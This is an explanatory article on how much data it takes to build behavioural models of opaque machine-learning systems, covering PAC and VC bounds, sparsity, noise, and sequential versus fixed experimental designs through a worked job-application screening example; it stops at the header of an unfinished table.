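# How much data it takes to model the behaviour of an opaque learned system, and when sequential experiments reduce it

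## What does it mean to build a model of an opaque system's behaviour?

Model induction means inferring a model of a system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. It is usually applied to machine-learning systems, especially neural networks. These systems are called opaque, or black boxes, because an investigator can observe their answers but has no access to their internal workings or does not understand them. The result is a behavioural model, a simpler object that predicts the system's answers. It may be a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, which sorts each case by a sequence of tests on its features. Many authors call this model a surrogate or a proxy. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also lists model distillation, the student-teacher approach and reprojection as names for model induction.

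The number of observations needed to build a behavioural model depends on how much the investigator wants it to predict, which models they are willing to consider, and how the inputs are chosen.

### Two kinds of opacity

Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, a review for psychologists, give two reasons why the inside of a system may be of no help. Outsiders may not be allowed to look at it, or they may be unable to understand what they see. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, mention COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will reoffend, whose maker keeps the model secret. A network can also be opaque when all its weights are public. Taylor and Taylor point out that 50 years would not be long enough to read every parameter of some image classifiers, and they doubt that reading them would help. French law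 requires parameters and operations to be disclosed in some circumstances, but they think this information would mean nothing to any user.

An investigator who has the weights can run the network privately, as often as the computing budget allows. An investigator without them depends on the owner, who may charge for each answer, limit the number of answers, or provide only a file of past decisions.

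Two properties of neural networks help to explain why access does not bring understanding. Networks are sub-symbolic, meaning that they store what they have learned in numerical weights rather than in explicit rules or named concepts. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, contrast them with early AI systems, which drew logical inferences and could print a trace of their steps. Many networks are also monolithic, in that they have no separate parts that an investigator could test on their own through known interfaces, as an engineer can remove a car's alternator and test it. The two properties are distinct, since a tangled program of explicit rules can be monolithic, and an engineer can build a system from several networks with testable connections between them.

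### A screening system

To illustrate the other terms, suppose an organisation sorts applications with a system that reads 20 yes/no features of each applicant and answers accept or reject. Its hidden rule is a set of conditions, each requiring a yes or a no on one feature. The system accepts applicants who meet every condition and rejects everyone else. The rule might require a yes to "holds a licence" and a no to "has an unpaid fine", and ignore the other 18 features.

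The investigator knows the 20 features but not which of them count, how many count, or what values they must have. A query is one completed form and its verdict. The same form always gets the same verdict. A rejection does not show which conditions the applicant failed, or how many, so the investigator cannot test the conditions separately.

Guidotti and colleagues describe a broadly similar screening program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used on applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The application forms didn't mention ethnicity, but the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth, and made women and ethnic minorities less likely to get an interview. The invented system is easier to study because the investigator has the complete list of features, and each feature is either yes or no.

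### Fidelity and the hypothesis class

Fidelity is the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the behavioural model and the system agree. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish it from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth. If the screening system rejects good applicants, a faithful model of it rejects them too, and the resulting low accuracy is not a flaw in the model.

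The distribution is an essential part of the definition. Suppose the hidden rule is so strict that almost no randomly completed form passes. A model that predicts rejection for every form would then have high fidelity on random forms, although it contains no information about whom the system accepts. The same model could do badly on forms from real applicants, many of whom may have the required licence.

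The investigator must also choose a hypothesis class, which is the set of models to consider. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016) uses a set of short programs that return 0 or 1. It searches for a program that disagrees little with the black box on inputs near the case in question, and it penalises longer or deeper programs. For the screening system, the natural class is the set of all conjunctions, which are rules of the form "these features must have these values". A wider class would add M-of-N rules, which require an applicant to satisfy any M out of N listed conditions. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) describes algorithms for extracting both kinds of rule. The widest class contains every possible way of assigning accept or reject to the forms.

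A wide class of candidate models is more likely than a narrow one to contain a correct description of the system, but it takes longer to search because there are more candidates to eliminate. An investigator who considers only conjunctions, which require every condition to hold, can never arrive at an M-of-N rule, which requires only M of its N conditions, however much data they collect.

### Four targets

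Model induction can aim at quite different things, and a figure such as "a thousand queries" means little until someone says which.

The least ambitious target is a single score, such as the share of applicants that the system accepts or a language model's mark on a benchmark, which is a standardised set of test questions. A score measures how often something happens but may not show why. Taylor and Taylor warn that a model may do well for reasons unrelated to its inventor's latest innovation. A richer set of scores can support some prediction. Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives the example of a self-driving car tested with varying numbers of bends in the road and amounts of fog. An investigator can use the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how well the car handles each difficulty, and so forecast its performance in a new combination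 of the two.

A more ambitious model is a rule that explains one behaviour, such as why the system rejected a particular applicant. Guidotti and colleagues call this outcome explanation and separate it from explanation of the whole model. It requires less than explaining the whole model, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) accordingly rates rules for a single input or its neighbourhood as more faithful than rules for all inputs. But the neighbourhood can be uninformative. If an applicant fails one condition, changing that feature turns the rejection into an acceptance and reveals the condition. If the applicant fails two, changing any single feature makes no difference, so a local investigation finds nothing.

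The third target is a mechanism that predicts behaviour in new situations. To illustrate the difficulty, Voudouris uses a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch. She may have understood the latch, copied people, found the method by trial and error, or gone through a long training. All four accounts fit what she did, and no number of further observations at the same door would settle which is right. Testing her at a different door could help, because a cat that understood latches could probably open it and a cat trained on the old door probably could not.

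The same ambiguity arises with machines. Given a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", several earlier language models correctly predicted that a character who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When experimenters changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. Testing the models on a second set of opaque bags would have raised their score without revealing this failure.

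"Mechanism" also has a stronger sense. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) looks for mechanisms in the network's functional organisation. An investigator restricted to inputs and outputs can usually make only the weaker claim that certain properties of the input cause certain answers and will continue to do so under untested conditions.

The most demanding target is an exact copy of the function, a model that gives the system's answer on every possible input. Even an exact copy would not reveal the system's internal procedure, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps. Nor would it guarantee understanding, since a second neural network that matched the first on every input would be just as hard to follow. In the screening example, the last two targets coincide, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the verdict for every form. But with a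 network that classifies photographs, an investigator may learn what drives its answers long before being able to reproduce all of them.

### Three ways of gathering data

Guidotti and colleagues ask whether the investigator can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, but they leave the question aside for lack of literature. The answer determines which of three procedures is available.

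In passive sampling, the investigator observes the system on inputs that come from ordinary use, such as last year's application files, or from a random draw. Forms that the investigator fills in by tossing a coin for each feature also count as passive, because the investigator doesn't choose them with rival hypotheses in mind.

A fixed design is a set of queries that the investigator chooses before seeing any answer. The investigator might write 50 forms, each with a purpose, send them off together and read all the verdicts at the end. Partial dependence plots, as Taylor and Taylor describe them, use a fixed design. To see how a car accident model's predictions depend on driving experience, the analyst sets every driver's experience to zero years, then one, then two, and records the average prediction each time.

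In sequential, or adaptive, testing, the answers received so far determine the next query or whether to stop. The investigator sends one form and waits for the decision before filling in the next. Searches for counterfactual examples are sequential because the program alters a feature step by step until the decision changes.

Unlike passive sampling, a fixed design lets the investigator choose the inputs, and sequential testing adds only the ability to use earlier answers when choosing later ones. Comparing an adaptive method with random sampling therefore measures the combined benefit of both, and the investigator may credit adaptivity with a reduction in data that a well-planned batch would also have achieved. Measuring the benefit of adaptivity alone requires a comparison with a good fixed design.

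### From rule extraction to explainable AI

Model induction grew out of attempts in the 1990s to extract readable rules from neural networks. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gave the usual motive, which was that networks worked well in practice but critics complained that people could not understand them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the early methods into three groups that later surveys kept. Decompositional methods extract rules from the individual units of the network. According to *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011), pedagogical methods treat the trained network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

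Only the pedagogical approach is model induction in the full sense, and it works on any system that returns outputs. Earlier programs had searched for rules, but in 1994 Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network serves as a teacher that the learner can query efficiently. Their later program TREPAN used such queries to grow decision trees.

The phrase "model induction" came into wider use with explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started its Explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha list model induction as one of the programme's three strategies and define it as techniques that "experiment with any given ML model" to infer an approximate, explainable one. The other two strategies were to modify deep networks so that they learn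 explainable features, and to use models that people can read from the start. Gunning, who managed the programme, told AFCEA that an induced model would show what generally happens inside the system but might not be the exact algorithm.

### The case for psychologists' experiments

DARPA's definition contains the word "experiment", but Taylor and Taylor argue that the field rarely conducts experiments in the psychologist's sense. Psychologists have studied the human mind as a black box for about 150 years. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared response times on different tasks to separate stages of perception and choice that he could not observe. The method requires controlling what the subject receives and recording what the subject does. Researchers can do both with a machine, so the method should transfer whether or not machines resemble people. Taylor and Taylor stress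 that findings about human minds do not carry over.

Taylor and Taylor complain that explainable AI lacks "causal inference by the attempted falsification of a priori hypotheses". Many of its methods produce a picture or an example and leave people to interpret it afterwards, when they can easily see what they expected to see. In one demonstration, they gave an image classifier a photograph of a pug wrapped in a blanket. Its best guess was "bath towel" and its fourth guess was "three-toed sloth". They then used LIME, a program that explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model to the system's answers on altered copies of the input. LIME highlighted the same parts of the picture for both guesses, but someone who saw only the towel explanation would probably have found it convincing. Taylor and Taylor are criticising how people read such output, and they still value these tools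 as a source of hypotheses.

For Taylor and Taylor, a proper experiment begins with rival hypotheses and an input for which they predict different outputs. Their best example is Geirhos and colleagues' test of whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. Ordinary photographs cannot settle this, because a cat in a photograph has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. The experimenters therefore made pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified these pictures by shape, while the networks tended to classify them by texture. After retraining on such pictures, the networks relied more on shape, so Taylor and Taylor attribute the preference for texture to the original training photographs rather than to the networks' design.

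The developers of PilotNet, a network that steers a car from images of the road, also tested a suspicion about their network, which was that it relied on certain contours at ground level. They shifted only those pixels, then all the other pixels, then the whole image. Shifting the contours changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting the rest changed it little. This pattern would have been unlikely if the suspicion were wrong. The three conditions form a fixed design, which shows that a hypothesis can be tested without using earlier results to choose each experiment. An adaptive search does choose experiments that way, but it can run without a stated hypothesis.

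Taylor and Taylor argue that experiments of this kind can reveal mechanisms as well as relate behaviour to inputs, and note that psychologists have identified mechanisms of attention and memory this way. They also timed a network that can stop early on easy images. Its response times fell on five plateaus, from which they inferred that the network had five internal exits. This inference depended on timings as well as answers, and on a network whose structure affects its timings, whereas the screening system returns only a verdict.

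Machines are also convenient subjects because fatigue doesn't limit how many observations they can provide, whereas Taylor and Taylor estimate that a human participant yields about 300. Most trained networks also give the same output each time they receive the same input, so investigators seldom need to repeat a query. However, psychologists can generalise from a sample of people because people share a brain architecture. Networks can differ in design, so findings about one may not hold for another, which would then need its own queries.

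## How many observations are needed in principle?

Two calculations give lower and upper limits on the number of queries needed to model a system's behaviour. Counting the candidate models gives the minimum for any method. The second calculation gives a number of random observations that is always enough if the hypothesis class contains the true rule. For the screening system, the upper limit is about 80 times the lower one.

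### The counting floor

Suppose the investigator has listed all |H| rules that the screening system might follow and wants to find out which one it does follow. Any form divides the list into rules that would accept it and rules that would reject it, and the verdict eliminates one of these groups. In the worst case, each verdict eliminates no more than half of the remaining rules, so at least |H|/2^q remain after q queries. The investigator therefore needs at least log2|H| queries to be certain of identifying the rule.

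Lecture notes from the University of Washington present the same argument as a tree. Each fork is a query, each branch is a verdict and each leaf is a rule. A tree with two branches at every fork must be at least log2|H| forks deep to have |H| leaves. Different branches can lead to different queries, so this lower bound applies to sequential testing as well as to fixed designs.

A system with k possible answers can split the list k ways at once. Each answer then carries at most log2 k bits, where one bit is the information that halves the list. The general floor is:

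number of queries ≥ log2|H| / log2 k

If the screening rule is a conjunction, then for each feature it can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it. With 20 features this makes 3^20 rules, or about 3.5 billion. Identifying one of them takes log2(3^20), or about 31.7, bits, and each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so the investigator needs at least 32 verdicts. If the system instead returned one of 1,024 possible scores, each answer could carry ten bits and the minimum would fall to four queries.

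Reaching the floor requires a query that splits the surviving rules evenly at every step, and such a query may not exist, so the floor is a lower bound rather than an estimate. Such queries do exist when the only unknown is a cut-off on a scale of k steps. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time finds the cut-off in about log2 k queries, or ten for a scale of 1,000 steps. The Washington notes contrast this with a needle in a haystack. A conjunction with conditions on all 20 features accepts exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible forms. The floor for finding that form is 20 queries, but each rejected form eliminates only one candidate, so the search can take 1,048,575.

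These 20-condition rules are all conjunctions, so identifying a conjunction exactly takes about a million queries in the worst case, although the lower bound is 32.

The difficulty comes from the kind of question the investigator can ask. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) considers a learner who can ask any yes/no question. This learner could ask whether the rule is in the first half of the list, keep halving what remains, and always reach the floor. An investigator with a black box can only submit forms. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls this kind of question a membership query and studies it alongside several more powerful kinds.

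### How many random observations are enough

Most investigators would accept less than certainty about the exact rule. In passive sampling, where forms arrive at random, they have to, because an unlucky sample might contain only one form, repeated.

Let ε (epsilon) be the share of disagreement the investigator will tolerate, so that ε = 0.01 means a fidelity of at least 99%. Let δ (delta) be the acceptable risk that the sample is misleading, m the number of random observations, and ln the natural logarithm. Assume the class contains the true rule. After m observations, the investigator picks any rule in the class that agrees with all of them.

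Call a rule bad if it disagrees with the system on more than a share ε of the distribution. A bad rule matches the verdict on one random form with a probability below 1 − ε. If the forms are independent, it matches all m verdicts with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class has at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound, which appears in this form in lecture notes from Princeton University:

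m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the same result and trace the framework to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. It is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning because the rule is approximately correct, to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

In the screening example, ln|H| is 21.97 for conjunctions. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then ln(1/δ) is 3.00 and the bound is about 2,500 random forms.

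Now suppose that the investigator believes only three features matter but has no idea how they combine. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features from 20. Three yes/no features have eight combinations of values, and a rule can accept or reject each one, so each choice of features allows 2^8 = 256 rules. The product is 291,840, whose natural logarithm is 12.58, and the bound is about 1,560 forms. (The product counts some rules more than once, since a rule that uses only two features turns up under several choices of three. The number of distinct rules is 250,462, which gives a floor of 18 queries and hardly changes the bound.)

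Reducing δ requires far fewer extra observations than reducing ε. For conjunctions, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds about 390 forms, whereas cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the sample size by ten.

Another set of University of Washington notes expresses the bound in bits, using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. At most 2^b rules have descriptions shorter than b bits, so the sample needed grows in proportion to the length of the description. At 1% error, each additional bit requires about 69 more random observations, whereas the counting floor is one yes/no query per bit. Choosing the queries can close much of this gap for some classes, such as cut-offs, but none of it for others.

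Like the floor, the bound is a poor forecast of how many observations a particular investigation will take. It has to hold for every conjunction, every distribution of forms and every way of choosing among the surviving rules. Suppose that the rule has three conditions and that the investigator fills in each form by tossing coins, so that one form in eight is accepted. A simple method is to assume that the rule requires every value shared by all the forms accepted so far. Each further accepted form eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant features. After ten acceptances, which take about 80 forms on average, the chance that any of the 17 irrelevant features remains is about 3%. The investigator would therefore usually find the exact rule with about 80 forms, far fewer than the 2,500 that the bound guarantees will be enough.

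### The assumed class decides the cost

If the investigator assumes nothing about the rule, each of the 1,048,576 forms can have either verdict, whatever the verdicts on the others, so the class contains 2^1,048,576 functions. For every function that accepts an unseen form, another function rejects it and agrees with the first everywhere else. The verdicts received so far cannot distinguish these two functions, so the investigator can only guess, and a guess will be right half the time on average.

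To reach 1% error when forms are equally likely, the investigator can therefore leave no more than 2% of them unseen, which means seeing the other 98%, or about 1.03 million forms. Random draws repeat forms already seen, so covering 98% takes about 4.1 million draws.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a general version, the No-Free-Lunch theorem. For any learning method and any sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is some function and some distribution for which the method has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A different method would succeed on the same task, for instance one that considered only a small class of functions containing the right one, but it would fail on other tasks.

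| What the investigator assumes | Number of rules | Minimum yes/no queries to identify the rule | Random forms that suffice for 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the 20 features matter, in any way | about 250,000 | 18 | about 1,560 |
| The rule is a conjunction | about 3.5 billion | 32 | about 2,500 |
| Ten of the 20 features matter, in any way | more than 2^1,041 | 1,042 | about 72,500 |
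| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 4.1 million |

Every row uses the same system and the same forms. The first three figures in the last column hold with 95% confidence, and the fourth is an average.

Looney's experiment in *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* shows the same dependence with real learning programs. He used a puzzle in which someone rolls five dice and announces a number, and the player must work out the rule that produces it. Each three counts as two, each five counts as four, and every other face counts as nothing. Looney gave several programs a growing number of examples until they answered every test roll correctly. The best general neural network, out of hundreds of configurations he tried, needed more than a thousand examples. A network with the built-in assumption that the order of the dice is irrelevant needed six. A linear model that received only the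 number of dice showing each face also needed six, although Looney concedes that this choice of inputs had more or less solved the puzzle in advance. A linear model that received the raw face values could not succeed, because the announced number isn't a linear function of those values.

The network that ignored the order of the dice would have failed completely if the order had mattered. A narrow class of models reduces the data needed only when the assumption behind it is true, and the investigator has to make that assumption before the data can support it.

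### Sparse rules

For opaque systems with many inputs, the most useful assumption is often sparsity, meaning that the rule depends on only a few of the available features. If k of n features matter, the number of candidate rules is at most the number of ways to choose k features times 2^(2^k). The logarithm of that number grows slowly with n but exponentially with k. If three features matter, increasing the number of features on the form from 20 to 1,000 raises the bound from about 1,560 forms to about 2,750. With 20 features, the bound is about 5,800 if six matter, and it reaches the 72,500 in the table if ten matter.

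Jha's *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI* applies this to decision-making programs that an investigator can query at will. In one example, a user asks why a route planner on a 50-by-50 grid avoided a certain cell, and the answer may depend on only a few of the obstacles on the map. Jha's two algorithms find the relevant features with a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the size of the vocabulary, the list of all features that an explanation might mention. The vocabulary can therefore be large, since irrelevant features require few extra examples. Without sparsity, the number of examples grows exponentially in the general case. The algorithms choose their queries, so their counts are not directly comparable with the passive bound, but both depend on the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

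An investigator can also use sparsity to decide when to stop sampling. If a rule depends on at most k features and is not constant, its rarer answer must occur on at least one in 2^k inputs. Jha uses this to show that 2^k ln(1/(1 − κ)) random inputs with identical answers are enough to conclude, with confidence κ, that the answer never changes. At 95% confidence, that is 24 inputs for three features and about 3,070 for ten.

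Jha observes that explanations are typically sparse but does not prove that any given system is. A network that gives a little weight to all 20 features is not sparse, even if its rule is easy to state. An investigator who assumes that only three features matter may find that no candidate fits the network's answers, which reveals the mistake. If the sample is small, however, a wrong candidate may still fit the answers.

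### Infinite classes

When a cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, the class of possible rules is infinite, so we can't calculate how many observations are needed by counting the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ln(2/δ)/ε random points are still enough to learn such a cut-off, which is about 370 points for 1% error and 95% confidence.

The amount of data needed depends on the capacity of the class, meaning how many different patterns of answers its rules can reproduce. Capacity is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that accept every score above a cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because a cut-off can be chosen to accept or reject any single score, but no cut-off accepts the lower of two different scores and rejects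 the higher. Rules that accept every point on a plane inside a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 4.

Identifying a conjunction on 20 features (a rule that accepts a form only if certain features have the required answers) takes at least 20 observations in the worst case. Suppose there are 20 forms, each with a single "no" on a different feature. A rule that requires "yes" on some set of features rejects the forms whose "no" falls in that set and accepts the rest. Any combination of verdicts is therefore possible, so the verdict on the last form can't be predicted from the other 19.

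This is the problem of the unrestricted class on a smaller scale. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David sum it up in the remark, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning from random samples when the distribution is unknown. If d is the VC dimension and the true rule is in the class, the necessary sample grows roughly as

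m ∝ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and the known upper bound has a further factor of ln(1/ε) on d.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the matching minimum in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. For an error ε of at most 1/8 and a confidence of at least 99%, any passive method needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) samples on some distribution, however much computing power it has. Their proof uses a distribution in which one input is very common and the informative inputs are rare, so most observations are wasted. For conjunctions at 1% error, the minimum is 60 samples, while about 2,660 are guaranteed to be enough at the same confidence. The gap is wide because they made no serious attempt to optimise the constants. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of features divided by ε.

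Limits on computing time can also raise the data requirement. Suppose the system accepts anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. With unlimited computing time, the number of samples needed is still of the order of n/ε. But finding three lists that fit the data is computationally hard, and the best efficient method that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues knew searched a wider class of rules, which raised the requirement to the order of n^3/ε. With 20 features, that is 400 times as many samples, ignoring constants.

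The number of adjustable parameters is a rough guide to capacity. It often equals the VC dimension, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example with one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, a rule based on a sine wave that can oscillate as fast as necessary. They also suggest a practical shortcut, which is to count the versions of a model that a computer can store. If each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, commonly 64, a model with p parameters has at most 2^(64p) versions. For a network with 1,000 weights and 1% error, the passive bound is then about 4.4 million samples. That is more than the number of possible screening forms, so the guarantee is useless there. According to the University of British Columbia's *CS340 Machine learning Lecture 5*, such bounds are very loose because they don't depend on the data actually observed. Measured query counts for real networks are a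 better guide to how many queries are needed in practice.

### Noisy answers and a class without the true rule

A single disagreement is no longer enough to eliminate a rule if the system sometimes answers at random, as a language model may, or if no rule in the class describes it exactly. Every rule will then disagree with some observations, so the investigator must compare rates of disagreement.

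That is much harder. The difference between a rule that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 11% of the time is 0.01, and the observed rates fluctuate by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To measure a difference of ε, the investigator needs a sample that grows as 1/ε². A bound from the University of Wisconsin makes this explicit:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

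With this many samples, the chosen rule's true error will exceed its error on the sample by no more than ε. For conjunctions, with the same ε and δ as before, this takes about 125,000 samples, 50 times the earlier figure. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a stricter criterion, which requires the chosen rule's true error to be within ε of the lowest in the class. Their bound is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 513,000 samples. They also give a lower bound that grows as 1/ε², so no better analysis or method can avoid that growth in the worst case.

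Even with this larger sample, the result is weaker, because the investigator comes close only to the best rule in the class, which may be poor. If the screening system follows a 2-of-3 rule and the investigator considers only conjunctions, the best conjunction is wrong on a quarter of random forms. Half a million observations would bring the investigator's error to within one percentage point of that 25%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the 25% the approximation error. Any error above it is the estimation error, which comes from the limited sample.

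Random noise is less damaging if it is independent each time and the investigator can repeat a query. If a system gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the investigator can submit the same form five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. Noise also raises the counting floor. A verdict with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most about 0.53 bits, so the floor for conjunctions rises from 32 queries to about 60. Repetition doesn't help if the class lacks the true rule, because the same disagreements will come back each time.

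### Rates and rare failures

An investigator who wants only a single number can ignore the hypothesis class. To estimate how often the screening system accepts applicants, it is enough to count acceptances in a random sample. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error e is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true rate. The result is largest when p is one half, and for a margin of three percentage points it is then about 1,070. If the rate is near 10%, about 380 samples suffice. The number of features makes no difference, nor does the complexity of the system, so the same 1,070 samples would serve for a network with a billion weights. The formula relies on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use for their 1/ε² bound, holds without any approximation and asks for about 2,050.

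A margin of three points is useless for failures that happen once in 10,000 cases. For these, the investigator can use the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. An investigator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

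The rule of three is the passive bound for a class with only one hypothesis, that the system never fails. In that case ln|H| is zero, so m = ln(1/δ)/ε. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives m ≈ 3/ε.

All 30,000 trials must succeed, which is demanding even for a good system. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, the chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials is about 26%. An investigator who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

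### Conditions on the bounds

The figures for random sampling all hold under the same conditions, and real testing can violate each of them.

The system must stay the same throughout the observations. If its owner updates it partway through, the early and late answers come from two different systems, and a rule consistent with all the answers may not describe either system. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states this condition for the rule of three as a constant probability of failure.

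The samples must be independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 questions, produces 100 paraphrases of each, and finds no failures. If the system tends to succeed or fail on all the paraphrases of a question together, the 30,000 results give little more information than 300 would, and the rule of three bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 100.

The inputs the system receives in use must also follow the distribution from which the investigator sampled. Suppose a model has 99.5% fidelity and is wrong only about applicants with a combination of features that is rare in the sample. If 20% of real applicants have that combination, the fidelity falls to about 80%. Gradual drift during testing is less serious. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David extend the passive bound to independent samples from a series of different distributions, with a guarantee that covers the average of those distributions.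 The guarantee doesn't cover inputs from someone deliberately searching for failures.

Finally, the investigator must fix the hypothesis class before seeing the data. Someone who tries conjunctions, finds that none fits, and moves on to M-of-N rules has in effect searched both classes, so |H| must count the hypotheses in both. The correction is small if the investigator listed the alternatives in advance, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of |H|. If they invented the new class to fit the data they already had, |H| has no definite value, and they need fresh observations to check the result.

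## Why can a trained network without separate parts take more tests than a modular system?

Two systems that give the same answer to every input take the same number of queries to model, even if one is a page of if-then rules and the other is a neural network, because the investigator sees only the answers. If networks tend to take more queries, it must be because of the functions they compute or what investigators know about them beforehand.

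### The argument

The argument that monolithic networks need more tests depends on the investigator having no rule language, no separable parts, no readable internal state, and no guarantee that similar inputs get similar answers.

An engineer who writes a screening program chooses a language for its rules, such as conjunctions of yes/no conditions, and anyone who knows that language has a hypothesis class to start from. A trained network has no declared rule language, so the investigator has to guess the class. *Qualitative modelling of unknown interface behaviour* (Lee and Garrett, 2000) addresses this problem with a program that explores devices about which it has no prior information. Lee and Garrett rejected the usual curve-fitting methods because they had no grounds for choosing a model structure in advance. Their program instead records each change it observes and the circumstances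 in which it happened. This avoids a wrong guess, but the records give little basis for predicting what an untried combination of inputs will do.

When a network has no separable parts, the investigator has to test inputs together. The early version of Lee and Garrett's program allowed only one input to be active at a time, so it could never have lit a lamp that needs two switches on at once. They removed this restriction in a later version, but each added input multiplies the number of combinations to try.

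A system's answer may depend on earlier inputs through an internal state that the investigator can't read. Lee and Garrett's program uses only the circumstances immediately before each action, so it cannot model a delayed response.

Finally, a system may treat similar inputs very differently. Lee and Garrett did not assume continuity because sudden breaks are common in real data. An image classifier, for example, can change its answer when a photograph is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Suppose a system reads a number from 0 to 999 and returns a score. If the score changes by at most one point per step, 48 evenly spaced tests are enough to predict every score to within ten points. If the score can jump anywhere, the investigator needs all 1,000. Even when the score changes smoothly, the number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. The same spacing requires about 255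 million tests for a system that reads five such numbers.

### The arithmetic of parts

Suppose a delivery company's program prices parcels by weight, size, destination, speed and insurance, with ten settings for each. Five independent modules each turn one of these settings into a charge. If the investigator can observe each module's charge separately, ten tests per module reveal everything, which makes 50 tests. (If every quote lists all five charges, ten quotes are enough, because each quote can test a new setting of all five modules at once.)

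Now suppose the program returns only a final price and the investigator doesn't know how the program calculates it. There are 10^5 = 100,000 combinations of settings, and any of them could have a special price, so the investigator needs 100,000 quotes to be certain of every price.

The number of tests rises from 50 to 100,000 because the investigator doesn't know how the charges combine. Hiding the individual charges would add little difficulty on its own. If the investigator knows that the price is a sum of five charges, 46 quotes are enough to predict every price. One quote sets a baseline, and nine more for each module show how the price changes when only that module's setting changes. The investigator can't tell how much of the baseline each module contributes, but doesn't need to in order to predict the total.

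### When only a few factors interact

Some systems fall between a simple sum and 100,000 unrelated prices, because only small groups of their factors interact. For example, the company might charge extra for heavy parcels to one destination, which is an interaction between weight and destination.

Software testers have methods for such cases. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe a program that must run on Windows or Linux, on an Intel or AMD processor, and with either of two internet protocols. There are eight possible configurations, but four well-chosen ones include every pair of values, such as Linux with AMD. A set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors is called a covering array, and testing with one is called t-way testing.

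The case for t-way testing is empirical. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. They call this the interaction rule, and *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a series of studies from 1999 to 2004. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures. Pairs of values caused another 30%, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90%. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, nearly all the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six factors.

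Failure reports may understate large interactions, because a failure that needs ten simultaneous conditions rarely happens and so is rarely reported. NIST partly answers this concern by pointing to several studies in which tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

Finding a fault is easier than building a behavioural model. A tester usually knows what the program should return, so one wrong answer is enough to reveal a fault. An investigator trying to discover what the program returns has no expected answer to compare against and must work out how much each combination contributes to the price. The table shows the difference for the parcel program.

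| Largest group of factors that interact | Quotes that include every such combination | Quotes that suffice to predict every price |
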